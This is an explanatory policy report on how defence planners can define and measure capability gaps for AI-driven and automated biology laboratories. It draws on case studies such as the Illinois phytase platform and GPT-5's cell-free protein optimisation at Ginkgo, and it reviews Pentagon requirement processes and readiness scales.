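# Forecasting capability gaps in AI and automated biology laboratories for national security planning

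## Automated laboratories and the question security planners ask

In an automated laboratory, machines carry out most of the physical steps of an experiment, such as moving liquids, growing cells and taking measurements. In some, an AI system also uses the results to decide which experiment to run next and sends the instructions to the robots. Biologists use these laboratories to improve enzymes, look for drugs and refine manufacturing processes. Defence and security planners want to know how capable these laboratories are and how fast they will improve, because the same equipment could speed up work on a vaccine or on a weapon. In April 2024 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government on science, held a workshop on the subject and put the planners' question in writing.

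### One enzyme, four rounds

Bioengineers organise much of their work as a design-build-test-learn cycle, in which they design a biological construct, make it, measure what it does and use the measurements to revise the design. Work on phytase, an enzyme that manufacturers add to animal feed, is a harmless example. Plants store most of their phosphate as phytic acid, which most animals cannot digest, and phytase releases the phosphate so that they can use it. Most phytases work best in acid and lose much of their activity near neutral pH, but the acidity of an animal's gut varies along its length. Singh, Lane and colleagues (2025), in *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering*, set out to reduce this loss of activity in one bacterial phytase, using a robotic facility at the University of Illinois.

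Two AI models designed the variants to be tested. A protein is a chain of amino acids. In *Self-driving lab*, a University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign news release about the work, Nilmani Singh points out that a typical enzyme has more possible variations than the universe has atoms, so researchers can test only a tiny fraction of them. One model had learned from a very large collection of protein sequences which amino acids tend to occur in which surroundings. The other compared the phytase with its natural relatives. Together they produced a list of 180 variants, each with a single change.

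Robots built and tested the enzyme variants. A central robotic arm moved samples between instruments that made the altered DNA, put it into bacteria, grew the bacteria and measured how well the resulting enzyme worked. Scientists normally stop to check that each piece of altered DNA is correct. This would have interrupted the automated process every round, so the team developed a method that produced the right DNA about 95% of the time and skipped the check. In the first round, 55% of the variants outperformed the natural enzyme, and the best was 2.6 times as active.

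For the learning step, the measurements went into another AI model, which ranked variants with one further change, and the robots built and tested 90 of these in the next round. Over the following three rounds, the best score rose to 7.5, 9 and 11.1 times the natural enzyme's activity. Those figures come from a quick screen on broken-open cells. When the team purified the best variants and measured them more carefully, one was about 26 times as active as the original near neutral pH. The whole campaign took four weeks and 448 variants.

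People still chose the enzyme and the goal, devised the measurement, and programmed and debugged each of the seven robotic modules. Singh and colleagues place their system between "conditional" and "high" automation. They also report that the learning model's predictions matched the measurements rather poorly overall, although each round contained a few much better variants. The machines had optimised the enzyme for the test people chose, and the purified enzymes needed an ingredient of the screening mixture that no animal's gut contains to show their high activity.

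### Who chooses the experiment, and who can log in

The Illinois system is a self-driving laboratory, meaning an automated laboratory in which software also uses the last results to choose the next experiment. Many automated laboratories work differently. In high-throughput experimentation, according to *What is missing in autonomous discovery* (2023), robots generate data quickly, but human experts often design the experiments in full or settle them before the campaign starts. A forecaster who knows only that a laboratory uses robots therefore knows little about the software's role in choosing experiments.

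A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that customers operate remotely through software. Either people or AI may design the experiments. D.J. Kleinbaum of Emerald Cloud Lab, a company that sells the service, described the arrangement at the 2024 workshop whose proceedings the National Academies published as *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Laboratories for Biotechnology* (2024). Robots and human technicians run experiments around the clock. Because the customer specifies every step in advance, the record is unusually complete, but nobody can adjust an experiment partway through. Kleinbaum thought this change in working habits was a major obstacle to wider use. At that time, people still designed the experiments that cloud laboratories ran, and Kleinbaum put these laboratories about midway between a traditional laboratory and one that AI runs throughout.

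A self-driving laboratory can also be a cloud laboratory. Rapp, Bremer and Romero (2024), in *Self-driving laboratories to autonomously navigate the protein fitness landscape*, ran a self-driving search for heat-tolerant enzymes at a commercial cloud laboratory, with software choosing three designs a round for 20 rounds. Self-driving laboratories may still need human help. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, visited a materials laboratory in Berkeley where the robots work through the night. When a rack jams, everything stops and an alert goes to a sleeping graduate student, who logs in from bed and tries to fix the problem using the cameras.

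Official documents often use "self-driving labs" and "cloud laboratories" interchangeably. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, uses both as names for autonomous laboratories. The distinction affects how many cloud laboratories are counted. The essay *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* responds to a podcast guest who had put the number at dozens, perhaps a hundred. It identifies only a handful that an outside scientist or start-up could hire, with contracts at one of them reportedly starting above $250,000 a year. A 2025 count by the research organisation RAND listed 15 organisations worldwide, but according to the essay, most of those appear to be in-house platforms closed to outsiders.

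### Two kinds of AI

General-purpose language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from all kinds of text. They can answer a question about biology, write code for a robot or draft an experimental plan. AI-enabled biological tools learn from biological data, such as DNA and protein sequences, and produce predictions or designs. The best-known is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), AlphaFold's developers trained it on about 200,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out by experiment.

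The term "language model" can mislead here. Researchers call one of the two models that chose the first phytase variants a "protein language model" because it predicts amino acids from their neighbours, much as a chatbot predicts words. It works only with protein sequences and cannot hold a conversation. The Illinois platform also included a conventional language model, GPT-4 Turbo, which had the much smaller role of turning typed requests such as "help me improve phytase" into calls to programs that the team had already written.

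Language models have since taken on more of the work. The review *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* describes a newer system in which they read the status of the instruments and turn plain-language instructions into protocols that the machines can execute. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven language-model agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software, and found that they could take the first steps in operating specialist biological tools. Such agents could reduce the expertise that users now need. But their mistakes can be more serious than a chatbot's false sentence, because a wrong command to a physical laboratory can break equipment, waste scarce material or put someone in danger, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out.

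Readers of assessments of "AI in biology" need to know which kind of system each one covers. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a National Academies report, excludes general-purpose chatbots except as possible future assistants for operating biological tools. Its findings on what AI can and cannot do for biologists, including those who intend harm, therefore apply only to the specialist tools.

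### Why defence bodies follow the field

The US Department of Defense made biotechnology one of its modernisation priorities in 2019, partly because troops and civilians need countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against natural outbreaks and deliberate attacks, and need them quickly in an emergency. In 2025, the National Academies committee recommended that federal agencies set up a partnership with industry, similar to the US crash programme for COVID-19 vaccines, to provide AI tools and computing power at short notice. But the committee also judged that AI helps most with ideas and design, and does not necessarily make it easier to turn a design into a physical product. Building and testing remained the bottleneck. The committee thought better automated laboratories might ease it, so planners concerned with countermeasures need to track progress in laboratory automation as well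 as in AI models.

Defence bodies also buy large quantities of fuel, building materials and chemicals, some through supply chains that run abroad. The National Academies' *Strategic Report on Research and Development in Biotechnology for Defense Innovation* (2025) gives examples of what living cells might supply instead. The Department of Defense has funded work on biological production of jet-fuel ingredients, and researchers have tested how well cement made by engineered algae withstands tanks. Even after a striking laboratory result, much work remains before supply is secure, because a replacement has to meet the military specification, work at scale and compete on cost.

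Misuse is the darker concern. A government might need to deter anyone from a state to a lone individual, and a laboratory that does skilled work on demand could matter most to those who lack the skills themselves. SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm institute that studies arms and disarmament, regards cloud laboratories as a new kind of business that makes export controls harder to apply. A remote customer can use the equipment without taking delivery of it. The urgency of the danger is disputed. *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* considers it low for now, since providers work closely with each customer and ask what an experiment is for, but still recommends that they screen orders and customers before the technology improves. US policy has so far concentrated on the supply of DNA. The Congressional Research Service reports that on 5 November 2026 the White House released a policy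 requiring recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, who must verify both the customer and the sequence.

Finally, a rival might develop a capability first. In 2022 Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which examined, among other things, what would follow if China led the United States in biotechnology research and commercialization, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*. Officials can also easily miss an important advance, because research is spread across many countries and disciplines, and much of it happens in companies and universities that have no dealings with defence ministries.

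### The question as the National Academies put it

The National Academies already had a group working on that last problem, the *Standing Committee on Advances and National Security Implications of Transdisciplinary Biotechnology*. It brings security officials together with biotechnology experts from industry and universities so that the officials can spot useful work early and learn what stands in the way of adopting it. A planning committee working under it organised the workshop of 3 and 4 April 2024, which was funded by the Department of Defense and the commission. Joe Buccina, speaking for the commission, said it would use the discussions to prepare its recommendations to the government. He hoped for more productive laboratories and faster manufacturing, but worried that other countries might pull ahead, that AI models might give wrong answers or help someone make a harmful agent, and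 that automation would open new routes for cyberattack.

The statement of task on the National Academies' project web page covers applications, preventing misuse and what drives innovation. It also contains four requests relevant to planning.

One was for methods and information for forecasting how AI and automated laboratories will develop, at home and abroad. For the phytase work, that means estimating when a laboratory could do for almost any protein what the Illinois team did for two, and deciding how confident to be in that estimate.

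The sponsors also wanted ways to assess current and future capability gaps. A gap is the difference between what a country can do itself and what it needs or what a rival has. Future gaps are much harder to assess because both sides of the comparison change.

The Academies also made a more unusual request, for ways to identify inaccuracies in scientific and technical publications that might change an assessment. Analysts who take an exaggerated paper or a faulty dataset at face value will carry the error into their estimate of what a laboratory can do, and then into the forecast.

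The last request concerned how to weigh the national security costs and benefits of investing, or not investing, in these technologies. Not investing has drawbacks that do not appear in a budget, such as dependence on a foreign supplier or a vaccine that arrives late. The statement also allows methods from other fields that analysts could adapt to biotechnology.

The workshop's format did not allow it to settle any of this. The National Academies describe the proceedings as a summary by rapporteurs, and warn that the views in them belong to individual participants and do not necessarily represent those of other participants, the planning committee or the Academies. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, by contrast, contains conclusions and recommendations endorsed by a whole committee. The workshop speakers' claims about the main obstacles are therefore individual opinions. Frances Arnold,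 a Nobel laureate who engineers enzymes, said the greatest limitation on designing them from scratch was a shortage of data in a form that AI models can use. Charles Fracchia, who works on the security of the biotechnology industry, considered poor data integrity the single biggest threat to that industry. Kleinbaum, whose company sells cloud laboratory services, was also giving a personal opinion in estimating that cloud laboratories are halfway to full AI control.

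## What a capability gap is

A capability is what an actor can reliably achieve on a given task, under given conditions, at a given time. A capability gap is the requirement minus the capability, for the same actor, task, conditions and date. Where a lower figure is better, as with days or dollars, the gap is the capability minus the requirement, so a positive number always means a shortfall.

Nobody can test a claim about a capability gap unless it specifies the task, actor, conditions and date. Suppose an official says that a country "has a gap in automated enzyme engineering". The Illinois phytase campaign could count for or against this. If the official names no task, one person can cite the much-improved phytase as evidence against a gap, and another can cite the many proteins that nobody has tried as evidence for one. If the official names no actor, the claim might concern the Illinois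 team, whose robots already worked, or a defence laboratory that bought the same machines last month. The conditions matter because the purified phytase depended on an ingredient of the test mixture for its high activity. Without a date, no result can refute the claim, since the official can always say that it referred to last year or to the next decade.

### Fourteen days needed, forty taken

The numbers in this example are invented. A government wants to have a countermeasure, such as an antibody treatment, ready within 14 days of identifying a new pathogen. Its laboratories and manufacturers currently take 40 days, so the gap is 26 days.

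Forecasters expect better automation to cut the time to 20 days in three years. If the requirement stayed at 14 days, the gap would be 6 days. But in that time the government's epidemiologists conclude that an outbreak could spread faster than they had assumed, and planners tighten the requirement to 10 days. The gap in three years is therefore 20 − 10 = 10 days.

| | Needed within | Time taken | Gap |
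|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 14 days | 40 days | 26 days |
| In three years (forecast) | 10 days | 20 days | 10 days |

The laboratories will have doubled their speed and will still take twice as long as required. Someone who forecast only the technology would have predicted the time correctly but misjudged the gap, because the requirement changed for reasons unrelated to robots or AI. The requirement could also have become easier to meet. If better surveillance or quarantine slowed the early spread of a disease, planners could allow more time, and the gap would shrink with no improvement in the laboratories.

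The subtraction also works only if both figures measure the same thing. If the 14 days end when the first thousand patients have their doses, but the 40 days end when a laboratory has one vial, the true gap is larger than 26 days. The laboratories' capability is what they can do reliably, so it is still 40 days even if they once managed 20 in an exercise with every machine reserved and every supplier warned.

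### Four comparisons that go by the same name

The countermeasure example compares a need with the current ability to meet it. Defence planners usually mean this kind of comparison when they speak of a gap, and they can make it without knowing what any other country can do.

People also use "gap" to mean how far one country is behind a rival. This replaces the requirement with the rival's performance, which can change the result considerably. If a rival took 30 days to produce the same countermeasure, the government in the example would be 10 days behind, but neither country would meet a 14-day need. If the government took 12 days and the rival took 8, the government would be 4 days behind but would still meet its own need. Comparing countries properly requires more than two such numbers, and a later section covers how to do it.

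A gap between threat and defence is harder to define because the requirement depends partly on what an opponent can do. At the National Academies workshop in 2024, for example, James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience said that new structures designed with AI could make it vastly more complex to screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Diggans thought that screeners would need to predict what a sequence does, rather than look for parts already known to be harmful, as they do now. The gap could widen even as screening improved, if design tools improved faster.

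Finally, there is often a gap between demonstrating a capability and using it routinely. Frances Arnold, the enzyme engineer, predicted at the same workshop that scientific achievements would outpace the ability to use them at scale. If scientists found enzymes that could make a substitute for petroleum-based plastic, she noted, using them would probably mean retooling many established industries. Defence officials call part of this gap the "valley of death". Inside Government Contracts' *JCIDS Rewired* (2025) describes this as the stage at which many promising prototypes die while waiting for Department of Defense funding.

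Comparing one country's demonstration with another's routine use can suggest a gap that does not exist. For example, if a rival's laboratory announces that it has designed and made a new enzyme in a week, commentators might compare this with the months that domestic manufacturers take to bring an enzyme into production. Domestic laboratories may also be able to design and make a new enzyme in a week.

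### Risks, threats and wishes

A gap is only one part of a risk. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Capabilities-Based Assessment (CBA) User's Guide* (2009) treats the likelihood of a scenario and the consequences of failure as the main components of risk. A 26-day gap for a pathogen that will almost certainly never appear may matter less than a two-day gap for one that appears every few years. Leaders need separate estimates of the gap's size and the scenario's likelihood, because they may accept the estimate of size but dispute the likelihood.

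A threat is a person, a state or a natural hazard that could do harm. A threat can be serious without leaving a capability gap if the defence against it is good enough. The Pentagon document in which officials recorded gaps had a separate section for threats.

Research wishes are mistaken for capability gaps more often in biology, because the field has so many interesting goals. Some participants in the 2024 workshop hoped that AI would let scientists model every chemical reaction inside a single cell. This is a worthwhile scientific aim, but it describes a gap only once someone specifies what a defence ministry would do with the model and how accurate it would have to be.

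The Joint Chiefs of Staff went further and told analysts that a statement of needs "cannot be a plea for a miracle". Their example is a bomb that would land within 10 metres of its target in any weather. The US Army Air Forces could have asked for one in 1939, but no technology of the time could have provided it, so the Joint Chiefs considered such a request pointless. This advice is sensible for an officer whose document may start a purchasing programme, but it suits a forecaster less well, because the forecaster has to estimate whether something will become feasible. The airmen of 1939 did miss their targets, and an analyst looking several decades ahead would have been right to record that gap. A reasonable compromise is to record the gap and state separately whether anyone expects to close it by the date in question.

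### How the Pentagon looked for gaps

In March 2002, Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld sent a short memo complaining that the department's system for setting requirements was broken. He wrote that it kept requiring things it should not and failed to require things that were needed. The memo led to the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS) in 2003.

Its designers wanted the armed services to describe what they needed to be able to do before naming a product. Instead of "We need a more advanced fighter", a service would say "we need the capability to defeat enemy air defenses", which gives a reason and allows competing solutions. The designers also wanted needs to be based on how all the services would fight together, and they put one general or admiral in charge of monitoring each broad area, such as logistics.

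The capabilities-based assessment was the usual starting point. As the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe it, the analysts worked through three questions.

They began by defining a military problem, choosing scenarios in which it would arise, and breaking the operation down into tasks, each with its conditions and a standard of success.

Next, the analysts estimated the results of carrying out the operation the way the forces currently would, and looked for outcomes that were unacceptable under national strategy. They then traced each of these outcomes to its cause. The Joint Chiefs advised doing this for the present and again for a date about seven to ten years ahead, so that leaders could see when a shortcoming would start to matter.

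Finally, the analysts had to consider how to address the gap, whether with new equipment or through changes in policy, training and organisation. After the attacks of September 2001, for instance, US fighter aircraft patrolled over major cities in case of another hijacking. The Joint Chiefs suggest that an assessment with time to consider alternatives would probably have recommended measures such as better passenger screening and armoured cockpit doors instead.

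The failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Tehran in 1980 illustrates the middle step. The plan needed at least six of eight helicopters to reach a staging point in the desert, and analysts later estimated the chance of this at about 0.65. An assessment would have traced the danger to a lack of reliable long-range transport from ships. Describing the gap this way is more useful than calling for "better helicopters", because a land base closer to Tehran might have solved the same problem.

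An assessment could also find no gap. In 2002 the department cancelled Crusader, an advanced self-propelled howitzer, partly because its leaders judged that other systems already met the need. The Joint Chiefs warn that such a finding will be very unpopular, because somebody important will have pushed for the study believing a problem existed.

If the assessment found a gap worth closing, a sponsor wrote an Initial Capabilities Document, which set out the capabilities needed, when they were needed, the gaps, the threats and the recommended type of solution. Approval by the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a committee of the services' second-ranking officers, meant that the whole department accepted the need. A major equipment programme could not proceed without that approval. More documents followed as a programme advanced. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCIDS Manual* (2018) lists a Capability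 Development Document, a separate form for changes that did not involve equipment, and two forms for urgent needs.

The method was sound, but the process was slow. The first assessments that the council commissioned each took at least six months, and one took more than four years. An assessment of laboratory AI that took that long would describe equipment and models no longer in use. Others doubted that the analysis came before the decision. In 2008 the Defense Business Board, a panel of outside advisers, called the system "elaborately designed to identify gaps in pre-decided capabilities".

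### What the 2025 reform changed

The Pentagon has since ordered an end to JCIDS. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg gave the order in a memo of 20 August 2025, letting the individual services set requirements again after 22 years. The official text, the Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), is dated 7 November 2025 and uses the department's new name. It contains a passage that Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo* (2025) quoted in August.

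Under the memo, the Joint Staff had 120 days to withdraw the instructions and manuals that governed JCIDS. The oversight council had to stop approving requirements documents that concern a single service, as far as the law permits. The council remains, and so do the reviews that Congress requires, but the Joint Staff must now complete each review within 15 days. Commanders in the field can still submit urgent needs, through a process that officials must now simplify.

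Under the new system, the council each year ranks what the memo calls Key Operational Problems, along with the capability gaps associated with each. A new engineering group, the Mission Engineering and Integration Activity, studies the top-ranked problems, presents them to industry and organises experiments with possible solutions. A new board, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, then recommends which solutions should receive money from a dedicated reserve, beginning with the 2027 budget.

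The department still looks for capability gaps, but it no longer prescribes a single method for finding them. One stated aim of the reform is to turn gaps into working capabilities sooner. The memo does not mention capabilities-based assessments, but it does not prohibit services from carrying them out.

The change could help or hurt biology. Early experiments with industry suit a field where companies and universities do much of the work. But a slow countermeasure is a problem for every service, and no single service is responsible for it. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff observed that when a mission does not fall wholly within one community, either several work on it with little coordination or nobody does. Under the new arrangements, a shared biological need is most likely to get money from the reserve if it ranks high on the council's list or one of the board's two leaders nominates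 it.

### Technology readiness levels

Once planners have identified a gap, they want to know how close a possible solution is to being usable. They commonly describe this with the technology readiness level, a scale from 1 to 9. NASA engineers devised it in the 1970s for space technology, and the Department of Defense later adopted it.

| Level | What people have achieved |
|---|---|
| 1 | Scientists have observed the basic principle |
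| 2 | Someone has worked out a practical use for it |
| 3 | Experiments have shown that the central idea works |
| 4 | The main parts work together in a laboratory |
| 5 | The main parts work together in realistic surroundings |
| 6 | A prototype works in realistic surroundings |
| 7 | A prototype works where people will actually use it |
| 8 | The finished system has passed its tests |
| 9 | The system has done its job in real operations |

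The scale helps locate a technology between demonstration and routine use. It works best for a device that stays much the same from one setting to the next. A valve that holds pressure on a test bench will usually hold the same pressure in a rocket, and if it fails, engineers can often trace the failure to heat or vibration.

Melissa Kemp, a biomedical engineer at Georgia Tech, told the National Academies workshop that cells are dynamic and variable, and that small differences in source material or processing can greatly affect yield and quality. A method may therefore work in one laboratory and fail in another that follows the same written instructions. Moving a method to a different organism is an even larger change. Erika Alden DeBenedictis, whose organisation Align to Innovate builds biological datasets, suggested that researchers collect data to train models that predict how well a given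 microbe will produce a given protein. Until such predictions are reliable, researchers have to test each new microbe by making the protein in it.

A biological method can drop several levels in a new setting. A process at level 7 in one strain of yeast may be at level 3 in a different microbe, and moving from a small flask to an industrial tank can cause a similar drop. A single number for "the technology" doesn't show these differences, so planners would do better to give the level together with the organism, laboratory and production scale it applies to.

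Self-driving laboratories add a complication because the laboratory and its products are at different levels. The Illinois platform has worked on two enzymes in the building where its developers assembled it, which puts it at about level 4. An enzyme it designs might reach level 9 in animal feed, but this would do little to show that the platform could handle a third enzyme or run at another site.

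Subtracting one level from another also doesn't measure a gap, because the levels are ordered but the steps between them are unequal. Moving from 3 to 4 may take a month, while moving from 7 to 8 takes years. Planners therefore can't work out how much time, money or work remains from the fact that a technology is three levels short. The scale also doesn't include the planners' requirement, so a technology can reach level 9 and still be too slow for the task they have in mind.

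### Needs that nobody has written down

The definition is hard to apply when the technology is new. In its 2025 report on biotechnology for defence, the National Academies committee wrote that a biological version of an existing product inherits that product's requirements, but that for a truly novel product "requirements may not exist" and people have to develop them along with the technology. Without a requirement there is nothing to subtract from, so the definition seems to imply that there can be no gap.

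In many such cases, people find no requirement only because they look for one that specifies a product. In the late 1930s, British observers could detect approaching bombers only about 10 miles away, too late to intercept them. If the task is to detect bombers early enough to intercept them, Britain had a gap before anyone had thought of radar, and radar closed it. Planners could have written a requirement for more warning time without writing one for radar. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argue that radar "did not fill a gap" because it was a completely different way of doing things, and that analysts of the time would have asked for brighter searchlights and more spotters. But they are using "gap" to mean a weakness in existing equipment.

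The same approach works for much of biotechnology. Some participants in the 2024 workshop hoped that automation would allow small-scale biological manufacturing in remote areas. The military may have no specification for a machine that makes medicines at an outpost, but it could easily have one for how soon a wounded soldier there must receive a particular drug. Planners can use that requirement to compare the machine with a supply flight.

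A few inventions do something that no one had thought of wanting. The Joint Chiefs explain how to assess these with a deliberately absurd example, a box that can travel up to 90 days into the past, record what it finds and return. No requirements document has ever listed one. They advise analysts to work out how forces would use the box, choose scenarios for reasons unrelated to it, and estimate how those scenarios would turn out with present methods and with the box. Analysts should then report, with equal care, where the box makes an unacceptable outcome acceptable and where it does not help. The Joint Chiefs admit that they had no real cases to draw on.

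The choice of scenarios is the main safeguard against requirements written to justify a particular invention. Enthusiasts for a new organism or robotic platform can always write a requirement that only their invention meets, then claim a capability gap. A requirement drafted after the technology appears should therefore count as provisional until people who would be affected by the shortfall, and who have no stake in the invention, agree that they need what it does.

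Planners cannot rely on a requirement appearing unprompted. The National Academies committee found that many biological innovations lack a partner willing to pay for advanced development, partly because no requirement exists. Without that partner, developers have little chance to show that their product is better than what the forces already use, so nobody has grounds for writing the requirement. The section on defence decisions covers the trial facilities that the committee proposed to solve this problem. In the meantime, a planner can write a provisional requirement with a task, an actor, conditions and a date, calculate the gap from it, and label the result as depending on an unconfirmed need.

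## Measuring what automated laboratories can do now

Planners need a figure for present capability to calculate a capability gap, and forecasters need it as a starting point. Laboratories rarely announce this figure in a usable form. One reports the number of reactions its robots ran, another the number of operations, and another only that its building needs no staff. Researchers have proposed scales that rank how much a laboratory does without people, and separate measures of how well it performs.

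### Levels of autonomy

*Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering* (Beal and Rogers, 2020) adapts a car industry scale for self-driving vehicles. It treats the biologist as the driver and the laboratory's equipment as the car.

| Level | What the machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Nothing on their own | Essentially all the work |
| 1, investigator assistance | Single laborious tasks, such as moving liquids | Set up each task and do the rest |
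| 2, partial autonomy | Check their own work for known problems, or fill in the details of a plan | Supervise, and connect one step to the next |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Run several design-build-test cycles in a row | Step in when something unusual happens or a batch ends |
| 4, highly autonomous investigation | Carry out all protocols and routine analysis | Interpret the results against the goal and adjust the plan |
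| 5, machine investigator | Run the whole investigation | Set the goal and receive the results |

The largest step is from level 2 to level 3, because the machines must then connect stages that people used to connect. If the robots fail to build a design, for example, a level 3 system must at least avoid proposing the same design again. Singh and colleagues placed their phytase platform between "conditional" and "high" automation, which correspond to levels 3 and 4.

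The level alone is a poor baseline. Beal and Rogers judged that two early "robot scientists", Adam and Eve, had arguably reached level 4. According to the review *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, Adam formed hypotheses about yeast metabolism and tested them itself, and its makers reported the discoveries in 2009. A planner who tracked only the highest level demonstrated would have seen little progress since then. Yet in 2020 most laboratories were still at level 0, and generally available tools reached level 2 only in isolated parts of the cycle. Beal and Rogers compared the advanced systems to cars on a closed test course, because each did a narrow job after extensive preparation. They therefore treated scope, the range of work a system can do, separately from its level.

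Much of the work that had not been automated lay between the stages. People had to turn the output of one stage into the input of the next, and put protocols, stock lists and equipment details into a form software could read. Biologists had no standard way of describing a protocol to a machine. Beal and Rogers expected every laboratory to face this problem anew, since each has its own equipment and goals.

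Readers also need to check which scale a claim uses. In *What is an autonomous lab?*, Ginkgo Bioworks, which sells laboratory automation, sets out another six-level scale.

### Measures of performance

In *Performance Metrics to Unleash the Power of Self-Driving Labs in Chemistry and Materials Science*, Amanda Volk and Milad Abolhasani of North Carolina State University proposed measuring how often people intervene in a self-driving laboratory, how long it runs unattended, its throughput, its precision and how much material it uses. They also proposed measuring its "accessible parameter space", which *Do AI-driven chemistry labs actually work?* describes as the extent to which the system can account for all the variables in an experiment.

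Throughput is the easiest of these measures to advertise and to misread. In June 2026 OpenAI and the company Molecule.one reported a chemistry system that had run 10,080 reactions. The Shanghai system described below carried out 11,382 operations in one experiment. These counts are not directly comparable, because a single reaction can take many operations, such as picking up a tube, adding a liquid and closing the lid.

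The precision of the measurements limits what the software can learn from them. If repeated measurements of the same mixture differ by 40%, a 10% improvement is hard to distinguish from chance, and the software may base its next round of experiments on a chance result. Material use matters most when the sample is scarce or the ingredients are expensive.

Optimisation efficiency, or how well the software chooses experiments, is one of the most important measures and one of the most complex, according to Abolhasani. In the announcement from NC State, Abolhasani asks researchers to compare their software with a baseline such as choosing experiments at random. In a hypothetical example, a self-driving laboratory finds a good recipe after 500 experiments. If random choice would have needed 5,000, the software saved nine-tenths of the work, but if it would have needed only 600, the laboratory's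 advantage comes mostly from its robots, and a rival with similar robots and no AI would do almost as well.

### GPT-5 and the price of a protein

In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo announced that GPT-5, a general-purpose language model, had directed experiments at Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston and lowered the cost of making a protein. The method, cell-free protein synthesis, uses the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living ones. Scientists add DNA that encodes the protein, along with salts, sugars, amino acids and other ingredients, and the bacterial machinery makes the protein. The ingredients affect one another, so good recipes are hard to find by reasoning alone. The test protein glows green, so a machine can measure how much the mixture has produced.

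Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe six rounds of experiments over six months. In each round, GPT-5 designed plates with 384 small wells, enough for 78 mixtures in four copies each, plus controls. Software rejected any design the robots could not carry out. The robots dispensed the ingredients, usually kept the plates warm for 20 hours, and measured how brightly the mixtures glowed. GPT-5 then received the results, wrote notes on what it inferred, and designed the next plates.

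The new recipe's lowest cost was $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the previous best recipe, from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford. The yield rose from 2.39 to 3.04 grams per litre. OpenAI and Ginkgo took both of the new figures from small tubes that staff handled manually, because oxygen reaches the mixture more easily there than in the robots' plates. The Stanford figures also came from tubes, so the comparison is fair. But the new recipe made only 0.29 grams per litre in the robots' 384-well plates, which implies a cost of about $4,400 per gram. A planner estimating what this laboratory could produce without manual work should start from the higher cost.

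In *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026), Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty said that people at the two companies brainstormed possible projects, picked this one and set the limits within which GPT-5 worked. Ginkgo staff wrote all the instructions that the robots followed, prepared the bacterial extract and stock solutions, and bought new ingredients that GPT-5 suggested. The paper credits eight people with preparing and loading supplies and doing the manual experiments, and six with monitoring the laboratory remotely.

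Staff also improved precision by diluting some stock solutions and changing others so that the robots could dispense them accurately. At first, copies of the same mixture could vary by more than 40%, a problem described in GPT-5's notes. After the changes, the typical variation fell to 17%.

Human choices accounted for most of the reduction in the cost of a litre of mixture. That cost, calculated by multiplying cost per gram by yield, fell from $1,676 to about $1,283. By the same calculation, general ingredients such as salts and sugars accounted for only about $64 of the $393 saving. The rest came from using less bacterial extract and less DNA, which the standard procedure set at the same reduced amounts for every mixture. GPT-5 contributed by helping to find recipes that made more protein despite the smaller amounts.

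Even that contribution is hard to isolate. The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, when the team gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the Stanford group's paper. At about the same time, staff introduced a better DNA template and a better way of preparing the extract, so nobody can say how much each change helped. Jewett described the winning recipe as "broadly similar" to the Stanford one, according to Buntz, though Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* also quotes him calling the result "a pretty big deal". The best evidence that GPT-5 understood the chemistry is that it suggested replacing some expensive ingredients with cheaper precursors, a change central to Stanford's savings, before it saw the Stanford paper.

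The paper does not compare GPT-5 with random choice or older optimisation software. The setting called "random" still used GPT-5's designs, but the team did not score them before running them. Buntz reports that the Stanford group had tested 1,231 mixtures, while GPT-5 and Ginkgo tested more than 29,000. The result therefore shows what a language model and a large robotic laboratory can achieve together, but provides little evidence about whether GPT-5 searches efficiently.

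The reported total number of mixtures varies. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 on 580 plates. Smith and colleagues also use that figure, but their account of the six rounds gives 29,527 on 480 plates, and their counts for the individual rounds add up to 28,008. If the total was 29,527, throughput averaged about 160 mixtures a day.

Only two of those 480 plates had serious design flaws. In one, GPT-5 exceeded the permitted volume. In the other, a unit conversion error left every mixture with only two sugars. These designs had already passed the checking software, and the team asked GPT-5 for twice as many as it needed because some would fail the check. The reliability therefore comes from GPT-5 combined with the checks, and a laboratory that copied only the model would do worse.

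The team also tried one of its best recipes on twelve other proteins. A standard test clearly showed six of them, and a more sensitive test detected nine. OpenAI acknowledges that it has not yet shown that the improvement carries over to other proteins and cell-free systems.

### AutoDNA and 11,382 operations

Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' instructions themselves. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have given that job to AI as well. Their paper, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular operations*, published in *Nature* on 4 November 2026, describes AutoDNA, a system that operates more than 20 types of equipment. A user types a request, and a group of AI agents plans the experiment, writes the code for the machines, runs it and analyses the results.

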